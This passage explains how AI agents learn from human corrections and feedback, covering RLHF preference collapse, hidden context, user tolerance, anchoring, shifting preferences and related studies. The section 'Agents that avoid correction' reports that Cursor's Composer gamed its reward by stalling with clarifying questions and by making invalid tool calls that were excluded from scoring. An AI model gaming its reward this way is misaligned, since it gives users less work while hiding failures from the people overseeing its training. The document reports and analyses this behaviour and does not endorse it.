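Suppose there are two possible answers and the reference model gives each one half the time. The trained model's odds of giving the majority answer are then the odds among people raised to the power 1/β. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. A majority of 51 per cent becomes 60 per cent at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.01. If 70 per cent of users want short summaries, the model writes a short one 99.98 per cent of the time even at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. It can happen even if the reward model is perfect, so more feedback would not prevent it. Setting β to 1 removes the exponent but leaves the reference model's bias in place. If people are evenly split and the reference model favours one answer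 80 to 20, the trained model will also favour that answer 80 to 20.

Their solution is to replace the penalty with −log π(y), whose average is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. Write π* for the preference-matching policy. Then r(y) equals log π*(y) plus a constant, so the new objective is

E[r(y) − log π(y)] = −KL(π ‖ π*) + constant.

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other penalty of this kind works, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum.

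In practice, the new objective caused a problem because entropy also rewards nonsense, and nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense. The small model OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural text, so the researchers added a heavy penalty for text that doesn't resemble natural language. With this version, the divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, but neither model matched those preferences exactly.

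*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF reduces the variety of summaries, but also reports that some models are more varied than the target distribution. Which error occurs depends on the model and the dataset, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can correct either one. These findings are compatible with the argument about collapse under RLHF, which concerns the optimum of a particular objective. Imitation training has a different objective, and an RLHF run that ends early may never get near its optimum.

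Individual users would also not always choose a model that matches the distribution of preferences. Suppose 70 per cent of users want short summaries and 30 per cent want long ones. A model that does not know who is asking and writes short summaries 70 per cent of the time satisfies 58 per cent of requests (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always writes short ones satisfies 70 per cent. Matching the distribution is most appropriate when people use the outputs to learn what a population thinks. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know how many customers would prefer a vegan dish. They require matching only for questions that have no single correct answer.

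### How far more context helps

Defenders of learning from corrections can reply that these examples describe badly designed agents. An agent that knows the document type writes 100 words for emails and 500 for reports. An agent with a separate setting for each of the three users writes 100, 100 and 400 words. Within each document type or user setting, the corrections no longer cancel out, and the mean and the median are the same.

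When a model pools corrections from people with different preferences, the differences can largely cancel out. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tests a method of keeping groups' preferences separate, using 60 simulated raters in three equal groups. One group wants 20 to 35 words, another 60 to 90, and the third a technical style in 40 to 60 words. If each rater edited to the middle of their range, the mean would be about 51 words, which suits only the third group. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses models in which all users share one description of the possible responses, but each user has their own weights on it. If the users' diversity meets a condition given in the paper, the total loss from imperfect choices stays bounded however long the model runs. The same differences can therefore help a model that keeps users separate.

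The timing and order of corrections also provide context. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing it away from an obstacle also squeezes the bag. A robot that interprets this push in isolation infers that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues' robot instead looks for preferences that explain the whole sequence of pushes, including the later one that moves the second arm. In the experiments, people conveyed their objectives best to this robot. Wang and Fitzgerald also use the moments before a correction, assuming that, in the person's view, the robot's behaviour was getting worse until they stepped in. This information was especially useful for predicting when people would intervene.

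But every division of the data leaves fewer corrections in each part. One deployed system received 16 corrections a year. At that rate, a separate setting for one user who makes full edits has a typical error of 7.5 words after a year. If the agent also distinguishes ten types of document, each setting gets one or two edits a year and the typical error is about 24 words. That is still far less than an error of 200 words. For two users who want 295 and 305 words, though, pooling their edits would be more accurate, because the error from pooling is only 5 words.

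Some of the context may not exist in a form the agent can use. Suppose the user wants 100 words when her manager will read the summary and 500 when she needs it herself, and she decides who it is for only after the draft arrives. No feature of the document or the user separates the two cases, so the agent can write 300 words, guess, or ask. In other situations several people need the same output, such as one summary for a whole team, and someone has to decide how to weigh their preferences. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

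Context also does not remove an error that the user makes every time. The user whose word counter includes the heading still gets 270 words instead of 300 from a model trained only on her edits. Personalization makes the agent reproduce her edits more precisely, including the mistake.

### The size of corrections

Suppose one user wants different lengths for emails and reports, and another wants 300 words every time. If the drafts are 300 words long, the average correction is zero for both users, so a designer who plots it can't tell them apart. The average size of the correction, ignoring its sign, does distinguish them. It is about 200 words for the first user and about 24 for the second, if the second user's edits have the usual standard deviation of 30 words.

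The average size of the corrections does not have to reach zero for the agent to match the user's preferences, because ordinary scatter also contributes to it. To see how much the agent could reduce it, the designer can group the corrections by any feature the system recorded but the policy did not use. When grouped by document type, the corrections average −200 words for emails and +200 words for reports. If the user's edited lengths also vary within each type with a standard deviation of 30 words, the variance of the corrections is 40,000 + 900, and document type accounts for 98 per cent of it. If no recorded feature separates the corrections, a histogram with clusters near −200 and +200 words still suggests that the agent is missing something.

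Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a similar test for comparisons. Their model learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain, and attribute the rest to hidden context. They tried it on a dataset in which some people had judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others how harmless. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In a second version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop for the combined data reveals the hidden context in both versions. A single value would not reveal it, because r² was 0.53 for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second.

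They also used the ranges to choose responses more cautiously. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. The second version of their model did so 13 per cent of the time when it scored each response by the low end of its range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model.

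All of this requires feedback that shows how large the corrections are or whether they disagree. Drafts the user leaves uncorrected lower the average correction size, whether or not she likes them. If people score each output relative to the agent's average, the feedback averages zero under every policy, so a zero average does not show that the policy is at a rest point.

Clicks also hide the problem, because each click counts the same however far the length is from what the user wants. At 300 words, both users click "shorter" half of the time, so the designer has to vary the length to tell them apart. At 340 words, the user who wants 300 words clicks "shorter" about 91 per cent of the time, while the user with emails and reports still does so half of the time.

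## Outputs that people leave uncorrected

The size of a person's corrections can reveal a bad rest point only while she keeps making them. Sometimes she stops correcting drafts that are still not what she wants. The agent then receives corrections of size zero, just as it would from a satisfied user, and its drafts stay the same.

### Good enough to send

Suppose the user wants 300 words but edits only drafts that are more than 40 words off, and always edits them to exactly 300. The agent starts at 200 words. After each edit it closes a fraction of the gap between its draft and hers, first 1/10, then 1/11, then 1/12 and so on, which satisfies both step-size conditions. After n edits its drafts are 900/(n + 9) words short, so after the fourteenth they have about 261 words. She leaves drafts of that length unchanged, so the agent gets no more corrections. Every length from 260 to 340 words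 is a rest point, and the agent has stopped near the low end of that range.

With a first step of 1, the agent would have adopted her whole first edit and gone straight to 300 words, but only if she had edited all the way to her target. If she adds just enough to make a draft acceptable, the agent stops at 260 words. It also stops at 260 if she corrects it with clicks that each add 20 words.

Robotics researchers have modelled this kind of tolerance. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a person who compares the action a she has in mind with the action a′ she expects from the robot. She takes over with probability

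E[Φ(E[Q(a) − Q(a′)] − c)].

Q is the value of an action in the present situation, and c is the cost of intervening, such as physical or mental effort. The inner average is over the actions the person expects from the robot, and the outer average is over the actions she might want. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gain from intervening minus its cost into the probability that she intervenes, which is one half when the gain equals the cost. If she could have intervened and did not, Bıyık infers that the robot's behaviour was within an acceptable range.

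When she leaves the summary agent's 261-word draft unedited, it means that the 39 missing words are not worth an edit to her. If the agent counted every unedited draft as an endorsement of its exact length, it would settle even more firmly on 261 words.

The error she leaves in a single draft is small in the sense that fixing it would take more effort than it is worth for that draft. But an edit would also improve later drafts, and she doesn't count that benefit when she decides whether to make one. Over 500 summaries, she goes without about 19,500 words she would have liked.

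Tolerance does less harm if the length she wants varies from day to day. Suppose it varies with a standard deviation of 30 words around 300, and she still edits only when a draft is more than 40 words from what she wants that day. She then lengthens a 280-word draft more often than she shortens it, and the expected correction is about +13 words, so the drafts converge to 300. With a standard deviation of 5 words, she would edit a 280-word draft about once in 30,000 times, and the expected correction would be about a thousandth of a word. The pointing condition holds in both cases, but in the second, convergence would take longer than a user's lifetime.

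### Cutting without adding

Cutting a summary is easier than lengthening it, because adding material means going back to the source. Suppose the ideal length varies evenly between 250 and 350 words from one document to the next. The user cuts every draft that is too long to its ideal length and never lengthens one that is too short. A draft of x words in this range loses x − t words if the ideal length t is below x, and otherwise stays the same. The expected correction is therefore

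h(x) = −(1/100) ∫ (x − t) dt = −(x − 250)²/200,

where the integral runs from t = 250 to t = x. A 300-word draft, which is right on average, loses 12.5 words on average. Drafts that start above 250 words drift down towards 250, and drafts that start at 200 stay there because she never edits them. At 250 words she makes no corrections at all, although her summaries are on average 50 words too short.

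The drift looks like successful learning. With a constant step of 0.1, drafts start at 300 words and shrink to about 264 after 100 documents and 252 after 1,000, as the share she edits falls from 50 per cent to 14 per cent and then 2 per cent.

Unequal effort changes the length at which drafts settle only because the ideal length varies. If she does lengthen short drafts but closes only a quarter of the gap, the two kinds of edit balance at 283 words. If every document needed exactly 300 words, the same habits would bring the drafts to 300, because she would still lengthen short drafts and shorten long ones.

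The problem also arises with clicks. Suppose she clicks "shorter" on 90 per cent of the drafts that are too long, but "longer" on only 30 per cent of those that are too short. Let F(x) be the share of documents for which x words are too many. The clicks balance when

0.9F(x) = 0.3(1 − F(x)),

which gives F(x) = 0.25. The drafts settle at the 25th percentile of her ideal lengths, or 275 words, and three quarters of them are too short. Robbins and Monro's quantile method gives the same result with α = 1/4, except that here the user's habits determine α, probably without her knowledge. At 275 words she clicks each button on 22.5 per cent of drafts and ignores the other 55 per cent. A designer who sees equal numbers of both clicks could easily conclude that the drafts are at the median. Only the ratio of the two rates matters for the rest point. If she responded to 9 and 3 per cent of drafts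 instead, they would still settle at 275 words, but learning would take ten times as many documents.

### Faults that the person does not see

The user in these examples knows when a draft is too short, but people fail to notice other faults. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had prepared them by hand. The analysis used the last seven, of which four were wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors with wrong digits, about 77 per cent of those with a figure from the wrong cell, and 31 per cent of those they could see only if they understood the reporting rules.

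Half of the participants also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

Missed errors slow learning but don't necessarily change the final result. Suppose an agent learned from such corrections with a constant step of 0.1, and its tendency to make each kind of error shrank in proportion to how often people caught it. Both its tendency to get digits wrong and its tendency to break the rules would eventually disappear, but after 50 outputs about 1 per cent of the first would remain, compared with 21 per cent of the second.

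Mistaken corrections are worse than missing ones. One of the figures in Beck and colleagues' study was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly. An agent trained on their responses would move away from the right answer, because the average correction is in the wrong direction.

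People may not correct a summary that leaves out something they would want. Suppose an agent summarizes a report whose caveats take 40 words to state. The user would want the caveats if she compared the draft with the report, but she reads only the draft, where they look like padding. She cuts them when they appear and doesn't notice when they are missing, so her corrections teach the agent to omit them.

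Evidence from real workplaces is thinner. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to study which errors get past clinicians who answer patients with AI-drafted messages. It found 0.27 errors per draft among 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 among 1,438 that they discarded, so their choices did filter out errors. However, failure to direct the patient to more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used, a difference of one or two messages that could be chance. In a newsroom case study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), an editor attributed 11 of 15 major errors in finished news videos to the AI tool. The journalists had edited the tool's scripts but filmed the errors anyway. The count excludes errors they caught, so the share they missed is unknown.

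### Edits that stay close to the draft

People also tend to stay near whatever version they see first, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 people who labelled excerpts from conversations. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination and chose from 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Groups that didn't see GPT-4's labels chose 40 per cent of them, while groups that saw them as suggestions chose between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the interface displayed them. The theme "basing decisions on data" was applied to 4 excerpts without the suggestions and 19 with them.

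Some of the suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that people had overlooked, so the experiment doesn't establish that they made the labels worse. It does show that reviewing AI output can give very different results from working independently. The effect can be much smaller in free writing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 47 people in which an AI suggestion raised the word overlap between their text and the AI's from 0.093 to 0.108, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity in meaning did not increase significantly.

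*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners who wrote video descriptions for blind viewers, both from scratch and by editing higher- and lower-quality AI drafts. The better drafts saved time and effort, while the worse ones led to more deletion and rewriting. But a draft's wording could keep the beginners' edits close to the original, and they left some subtle inaccuracies uncorrected.

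The correction loop can still converge to what the user wants when her edits are anchored to the draft, as long as they move it towards a fixed target. Suppose she wants 300 words but closes only a fifth of each gap (μ = 0.2 in the earlier notation), so she edits a 200-word draft to 220 words. This anchoring slows learning, but the drafts still converge to 300 words. The share of the gap she closes can vary with the draft's length, as long as it stays above some positive minimum.

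A designer who treats the edited version as what the user wanted will still underestimate the error. The 200-word draft will appear to be 20 words short when it is 100 short. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared GPT-4's labels with people's using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

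Some drafts need less work than others, so light editing doesn't prove anchoring. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. Most of the difference came from properties of the text such as readability.

### Agents that avoid correction

The summary agent uses each correction only to decide whether to make summaries longer or shorter, so it cannot learn to avoid being corrected. Other systems turn people's responses into a score and train the model to raise it, which the model may do by giving people less to correct.

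This happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor converts the responses into rewards, updates the model, and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes to users' code. Composer was not penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. The company writes that, if left unchecked, editing rates "decrease precipitously". Its staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the behaviour.

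In a made-up example, a model receives a reward of +1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for one she undoes and 0 for a question. If she keeps 90 per cent of edits made without a question and 95 per cent of those made after one, the expected reward is 0.8 without the question and 0.9 with it. Training therefore favours asking even when the request was almost clear. Subtracting more than 0.1 from the reward for each question would reverse the incentive in this case.

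Composer also learned to make invalid calls to tools, such as a file reader, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so these examples could not lower the reward. Cursor now counts such calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is harder to hide from real users than in a simulated test, because real users are trying to get work done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. In this case the reward did not capture what users wanted, and monitoring revealed the failure while the reward did not.

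Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next change as she types, has an intended reason to stay silent. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has the expected reward

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

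The model should therefore show suggestions that have more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance and withhold the rest. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of coding, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

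Tab's designers chose when showing nothing is better than making a suggestion, whereas Composer's reward never made asking worse than editing. But withholding suggestions causes a problem in Tab too. If the model wrongly gives a useful suggestion a 10 per cent chance of acceptance and never shows it, no user can accept it and show that the estimate is too low. The training method relies on some randomness in the model's choices, so low-rated suggestions will occasionally appear. The more likely the model is to withhold them, the less often it gets this evidence.

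### Overrides that do not express a preference

People sometimes change an output they have no objection to. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinicians' reasons for overriding an AI system's recommendations into five categories. The clinician may know something about the patient that isn't in the record, or may disagree based on the same information. She may have no time to act on the recommendation, a clinic protocol may forbid it, or she may lack the skill or confidence to carry it out. Only disagreement based on the same information is a direct judgment of the recommendation.

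In Singh and colleagues' main example, a system correctly recommends that primary-care clinicians start a certain drug for heart failure. Seventy per cent of the clinicians lack experience with the drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. If the system treats every override as a preference, it learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. Once the recommendation disappears, nobody can accept or override it, so the system gets no evidence of its mistake, and the falling override rate looks like success.

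Acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without evaluating them, so the clinician's approval contains almost no information.

As a remedy, Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to skilled clinicians. Each response gets the weight β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's estimated skill in that area, from 0 to 1. The program estimates κ from how well its current model of good recommendations predicts the clinician's responses, uses the new weights to update that model, and repeats. This is circular, because a clinician who is right where the model is wrong will appear unskilled. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose checking the result against patient outcomes. They also note that the method needs clinicians of differing skill. If all were equally inexperienced, their overrides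 could equally mean that a recommendation was bad or that it was good but nobody could carry it out.

The paper presents a framework from a company that works in this field. Its percentages are illustrative and validation is still under way, but its distinction between types of override is useful. The user of the summary agent may cut a paragraph of statistics because she has no time to check it, although she would rather keep it. A summary agent usually has no later outcome, comparable to a patient's health, that would reveal the mistake.

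### Different targets, identical corrections

The user described earlier has an ideal length that varies between 250 and 350 words, and she cuts drafts but never lengthens them. A second user has no ideal length, only an upper limit that varies over the same range depending on the space available. She cuts drafts that exceed the limit and is happy with anything shorter. Both users would treat every draft the same way, so an agent learning from either would drift towards 250 words. That suits the second user but leaves the first with summaries that are on average 50 words too short.

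This is an *identification problem*, meaning that no amount of data can determine which of several explanations is true. The expected correction h(x) is the exact correction, θ − x, plus the person's systematic error b(x). For any other target θ′, an error of b′(x) = h(x) − (θ′ − x) would produce the same h(x). We can therefore identify the target from corrections only by assuming something about how the person errs, for example that she makes no systematic error when correcting drafts of the length she prefers.

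### Two tests

For a random sample of documents, the designer can ask the user to write her own summary, or state how long it should be, before she sees a draft. Neither the draft's wording nor the effort of lengthening it can then influence her answer. The user who only cuts would write about 300 words on average, which would reveal the missing 50 words. The user with an upper limit could write any length below it.

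The order matters because a draft can influence even the text that people write themselves. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who saw at least one AI suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it in their essays. For each suggestion they saw on a topic, they also wrote roughly two more words of their own about it. Some of this association may exist because the suggestions followed from what people had already begun to write.

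The drawback is that the user has to do work that the agent should save her. This may be a smaller loss when drafts are poor. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own. The test is also slow. If the user's ideal lengths are spread evenly from 250 to 350 words, the average length of 36 of her own versions has a standard error of about 5 words. If the agent asks her to write one summary in twenty, collecting those 36 versions takes 720 summaries.

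The summaries she writes herself can also be misleading about what she prefers. She may write 200 words because writing is tiring, yet prefer a good 300-word draft. If she uses the word counter that includes the heading, her own summaries will have 270 words, just like the ones she edits.

The other test is to deliberately shift the proposals and see whether the corrections change. The table gives the results for several users when the agent writes 270 or 400 words. All of them want 300 words on average, except the user with only an upper limit.

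| User | Her own version, on average | A 270-word draft becomes, on average | A 400-word draft becomes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes full edits | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Closes a fifth of each gap | 300 | 276 | 380 |
| Edits only drafts more than 40 words off | 300 | 270 | 300 |
| Cuts but never adds | 300 | 268 | 300 |
| Has only an upper limit | Any length below the limit | 268 | 300 |
| Sends everything unread | 300 | 270 | 400 |

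Shifted drafts reveal the user who sends everything unread, whose lack of edits is not evidence of what she prefers. They also help with anchoring: the user who closes a fifth of each gap adds 6 words to one draft and cuts 20 from the other, and a straight line through these two corrections reaches zero at 300 words. For the tolerant user, the agent can look for the lengths at which she starts editing, 260 and 340 words, and take the midpoint if she tolerates errors equally in both directions. But no shift can distinguish the user who only cuts from the user with an upper limit, because they respond identically to every draft.

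Shifting the length of drafts makes some of them worse for the user. Each 400-word draft makes her cut about 100 words or send a summary that is too long. If the length she wants varies around 300 words with the usual scatter of 30, 36 drafts shifted by 50 words in either direction are enough to estimate the share of the gap she closes with a standard error of 0.1. In medicine, a deliberately bad recommendation could harm a patient. Singh and colleagues recommend periodically bringing back recommendations that the system has come to rate as poor, and checking them against held-out cases.

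Bad proposals might also make people more suspicious of later ones. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when the first three figures were all wrong instead of all right, but their participants checked only seven more figures after that. A regular user who discovers that some drafts are deliberately wrong may react differently. Telling her beforehand is more honest, but it may make her check every draft more carefully than usual. Longer drafts could also gradually accustom her to longer summaries, which would change the preference the test is supposed to measure.

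## Preferences that change, with or without the agent's influence

In the examples so far, the user of the summary agent wanted the same average length throughout. Her preferences may also change for reasons unrelated to the drafts. Suppose her reports become more complicated, and the length she wants grows by d words a round. At d = 0.1, she wants 300 words at first and 400 words after 1,000 summaries, or 100 days at ten summaries a day.

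### A target that moves on its own

With full edits and steps of 1/n, the drafts average all past edits, so the first edit, which the user made when she wanted 300 words, counts as much as the latest. If the length she wants grows steadily by d words per round, the drafts fall short by half of the total growth, or about dn/2 words. At d = 0.1, they are 50 words too short after 1,000 rounds and 500 words too short after 10,000.

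Any other step sizes that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions would also fall behind. The conditions require the squares of the steps to have a finite sum, so the steps must shrink to zero. The agent closes only the fraction a(n) of the gap in each round, so it can match the target's speed only when the gap is about d/a(n), which grows without limit as the steps shrink. Steps of n^(−3/4) leave the drafts about 16 words behind after 1,000 rounds, and the gap keeps growing.

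A constant step a solves this problem. Write g(n) for the gap between the target and the n-th draft. On average, each full edit removes the share a of the gap, and then the target moves on by d:

g(n+1) = (1 − a)g(n) + d.

The gap stops changing when it equals d/a, which is one word at a = 0.1. But a constant step also leaves the drafts scattering with variance aσ²/(2 − a), so the long-run mean squared error is

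d²/a² + aσ²/(2 − a).

A larger step reduces the lag but increases the scatter. When a is small, the second term is close to aσ²/2, and setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives a³ = 4d²/σ². For d = 0.1 and σ = 30, the best step is about 0.035. The drafts then lag by about 3 words and scatter by 4, so the typical error is 5 words. The typical error is 7 words at a = 0.1 and 10 at a = 0.01.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a bound of the same form for any number of dials. With a constant step a, the average squared distance to the moving target after t rounds is at most a fixed multiple of

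(1 − μa)^t D(0) + aσ²/μ + (Δ/(μa))².

D(0) is the initial squared distance, and Δ² bounds the average squared movement of the target in one round. For the summary agent, μ is again the share of the gap that an average edit closes. The three terms come from the initial distance, the noise and the drift, and only the first disappears with time. If the user closes a fifth of each gap, the lag is five times as long, or about 14 words at a = 0.035.

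Minimizing the last two terms gives a step of (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3), or 0.028 in the summary example. This differs slightly from 0.035 because the bound leaves out constant factors. If the target moves very fast compared with the noise, the best step is the largest one the theorem allows. For full edits with a scatter of 30 words, this happens when the target moves by at least 7.5 words a round.

The bound has to hold for targets that always move in the same direction, so it can be much larger than the actual error for other targets. Suppose the length the user wants goes up or down at random by one word a round. These changes partly cancel, so at a step of 1/30 they contribute only about 4 words to the typical error, while the drift term in the bound is 30 words.

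A small constant step corrects a bad start slowly. With a step of 0.035, an initial error of 100 words takes about 84 edits to shrink to 5. Cutler and colleagues therefore recommend starting with larger steps and moving halfway towards the best constant step at each stage. They prove that this reaches the same long-run error sooner when that error is small compared with the initial one. The summary agent could use steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on until the 28th edit, and then keep the step at about 0.035.

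Cutler and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for single runs, which assumes that very large errors and changes of target are rare. If the bound must hold with 99 per cent probability instead of 95, its noise and drift terms become about 40 per cent larger.

### Sudden changes of preference

A preference can also change all at once. If the user's preferred length jumps from 300 to 400 words after 1,000 summaries, an agent with steps of 1/n needs another 1,000 edits to cover half of the difference. With a constant step of 0.1, it needs seven. An agent that stores preferences as written notes could switch after a single correction, if the user makes one.

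*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called PAHF. Before acting, the agent checks its notes about the user and asks a question if the request is ambiguous and the notes don't clarify it. When the agent makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and the agent adds a note or rewrites an old one.

The test had four phases. In the first, agents with empty memories learned the preferences of simulated users over five passes through the same tasks. In the second, they worked on new tasks for the same users without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences. In the third phase, the agents repeated the original tasks with feedback, but the correct answers were now different. In the fourth, they again worked on new tasks without feedback. In one domain, a household robot served 40 users. One of them, Alex, at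 first wanted herbal tea when drowsy and later an energy drink. The other domain was online shopping, with 20 users. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed correctly in the phases without feedback.

| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
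| Learns from corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the preferences changed, the robot that only asked questions did worse than a robot with no memory. Once it wrote a confident note, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept serving herbal tea. The agents that learned from corrections recovered. For the robot, asking questions as well as learning from corrections made no clear difference after the change, since the two scores are within half a point of each other. The shopping results don't show how much harm the change did, because every agent with a memory scored higher after it. The new preferences may have been easier to learn, or the agents may have benefited from the extra training.

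Liang and colleagues also prove why corrections are necessary. Suppose a user prefers one of two actions until some unknown round and the other from then on. An agent that is sure of its notes asks nothing, and if it ignores corrections as well, its behaviour can't depend on when she switched. If the switch is equally likely in any of T rounds, even the best fixed plan makes about T/4 mistakes on average, or 250 in 1,000 rounds. An agent that updates after the first mistake makes at most one mistake per switch. When some requests are ambiguous and the agent can ask k questions with m possible answers each, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

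K + γT/m^k,

where K is the number of switches and γ is the share of ambiguous rounds.

This result assumes that users answer truthfully and that each correction reveals the right action, which is a strong form of consistency. A summary agent that trusted every edit this much would be using a constant step of 1, so its estimate would scatter as much as the edits do. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no specific method for mistaken or inconsistent feedback. The simulated users were language models with written preferences, though in the shopping tasks a fixed set of rules gave the corrections. The experiments therefore show that an agent can replace an outdated preference when the feedback is clear, but not how well it would distinguish a lasting change in preference from a temporary one.

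### The same step, judged differently

An agent's earlier behavior can change how a user reacts to a proposal, even when her target stays fixed. Researchers had already noticed that people who train an agent give less feedback as it improves, but the trainers might have been getting tired. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that rules out fatigue.

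In one experiment, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each participant was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and saw examples of each kind of behaviour. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, and +50, labelled as praise and treats.

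Each participant watched the dog walk to the goal three times. On the first two walks it behaved as described, and on the third it took the detour in all three groups. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third walk. That step was the same for every group.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
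| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | p < 0.05, one-sided |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Feedback from the group with bad dogs differed from that of each other group at p < 0.01, after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The good dogs received slightly milder feedback on average than the alright dogs, even though only the good dogs had got worse. If people had judged the step only against earlier behaviour, the good dogs should have received the harshest feedback. The experiment shows that earlier behaviour affects feedback, but it doesn't establish the exact rule people follow.

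This violates stationarity, but it does not necessarily prevent convergence. If people compare each action with what the agent would usually do now, the average feedback is still a function of the current policy, and MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, for such feedback. If people keep comparing the agent with behaviour it has already given up, the average feedback also depends on earlier policies. However, the participants gave grades, and full edits may depend less on the past, because a user can expand a 260-word draft to 300 words without considering whether it is better than last month's.

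### When the user adapts to the drafts

The agent can also change the target itself. Suppose the user gets used to whatever length she reads, so that her target moves a fraction b of the way towards each draft. She still makes full edits, and the agent still moves a fraction a of the way towards them. Ignoring noise, the two updates are

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(θ(n) − x(n)),

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + b(x(n) − θ(n)).

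Multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, and add them. The two changes cancel, so bx(n) + aθ(n) stays the same for the whole run. Meanwhile the gap between draft and target shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b in every round. The two lengths therefore meet at

(bx(0) + aθ(0))/(a + b),

where x(0) and θ(0) are the starting values. If drafts start at 200 words, the target starts at 300, a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, they meet at (10 + 30)/0.15, or about 267 words. The agent has moved 67 words towards the user, and she has moved 33 words towards the agent.

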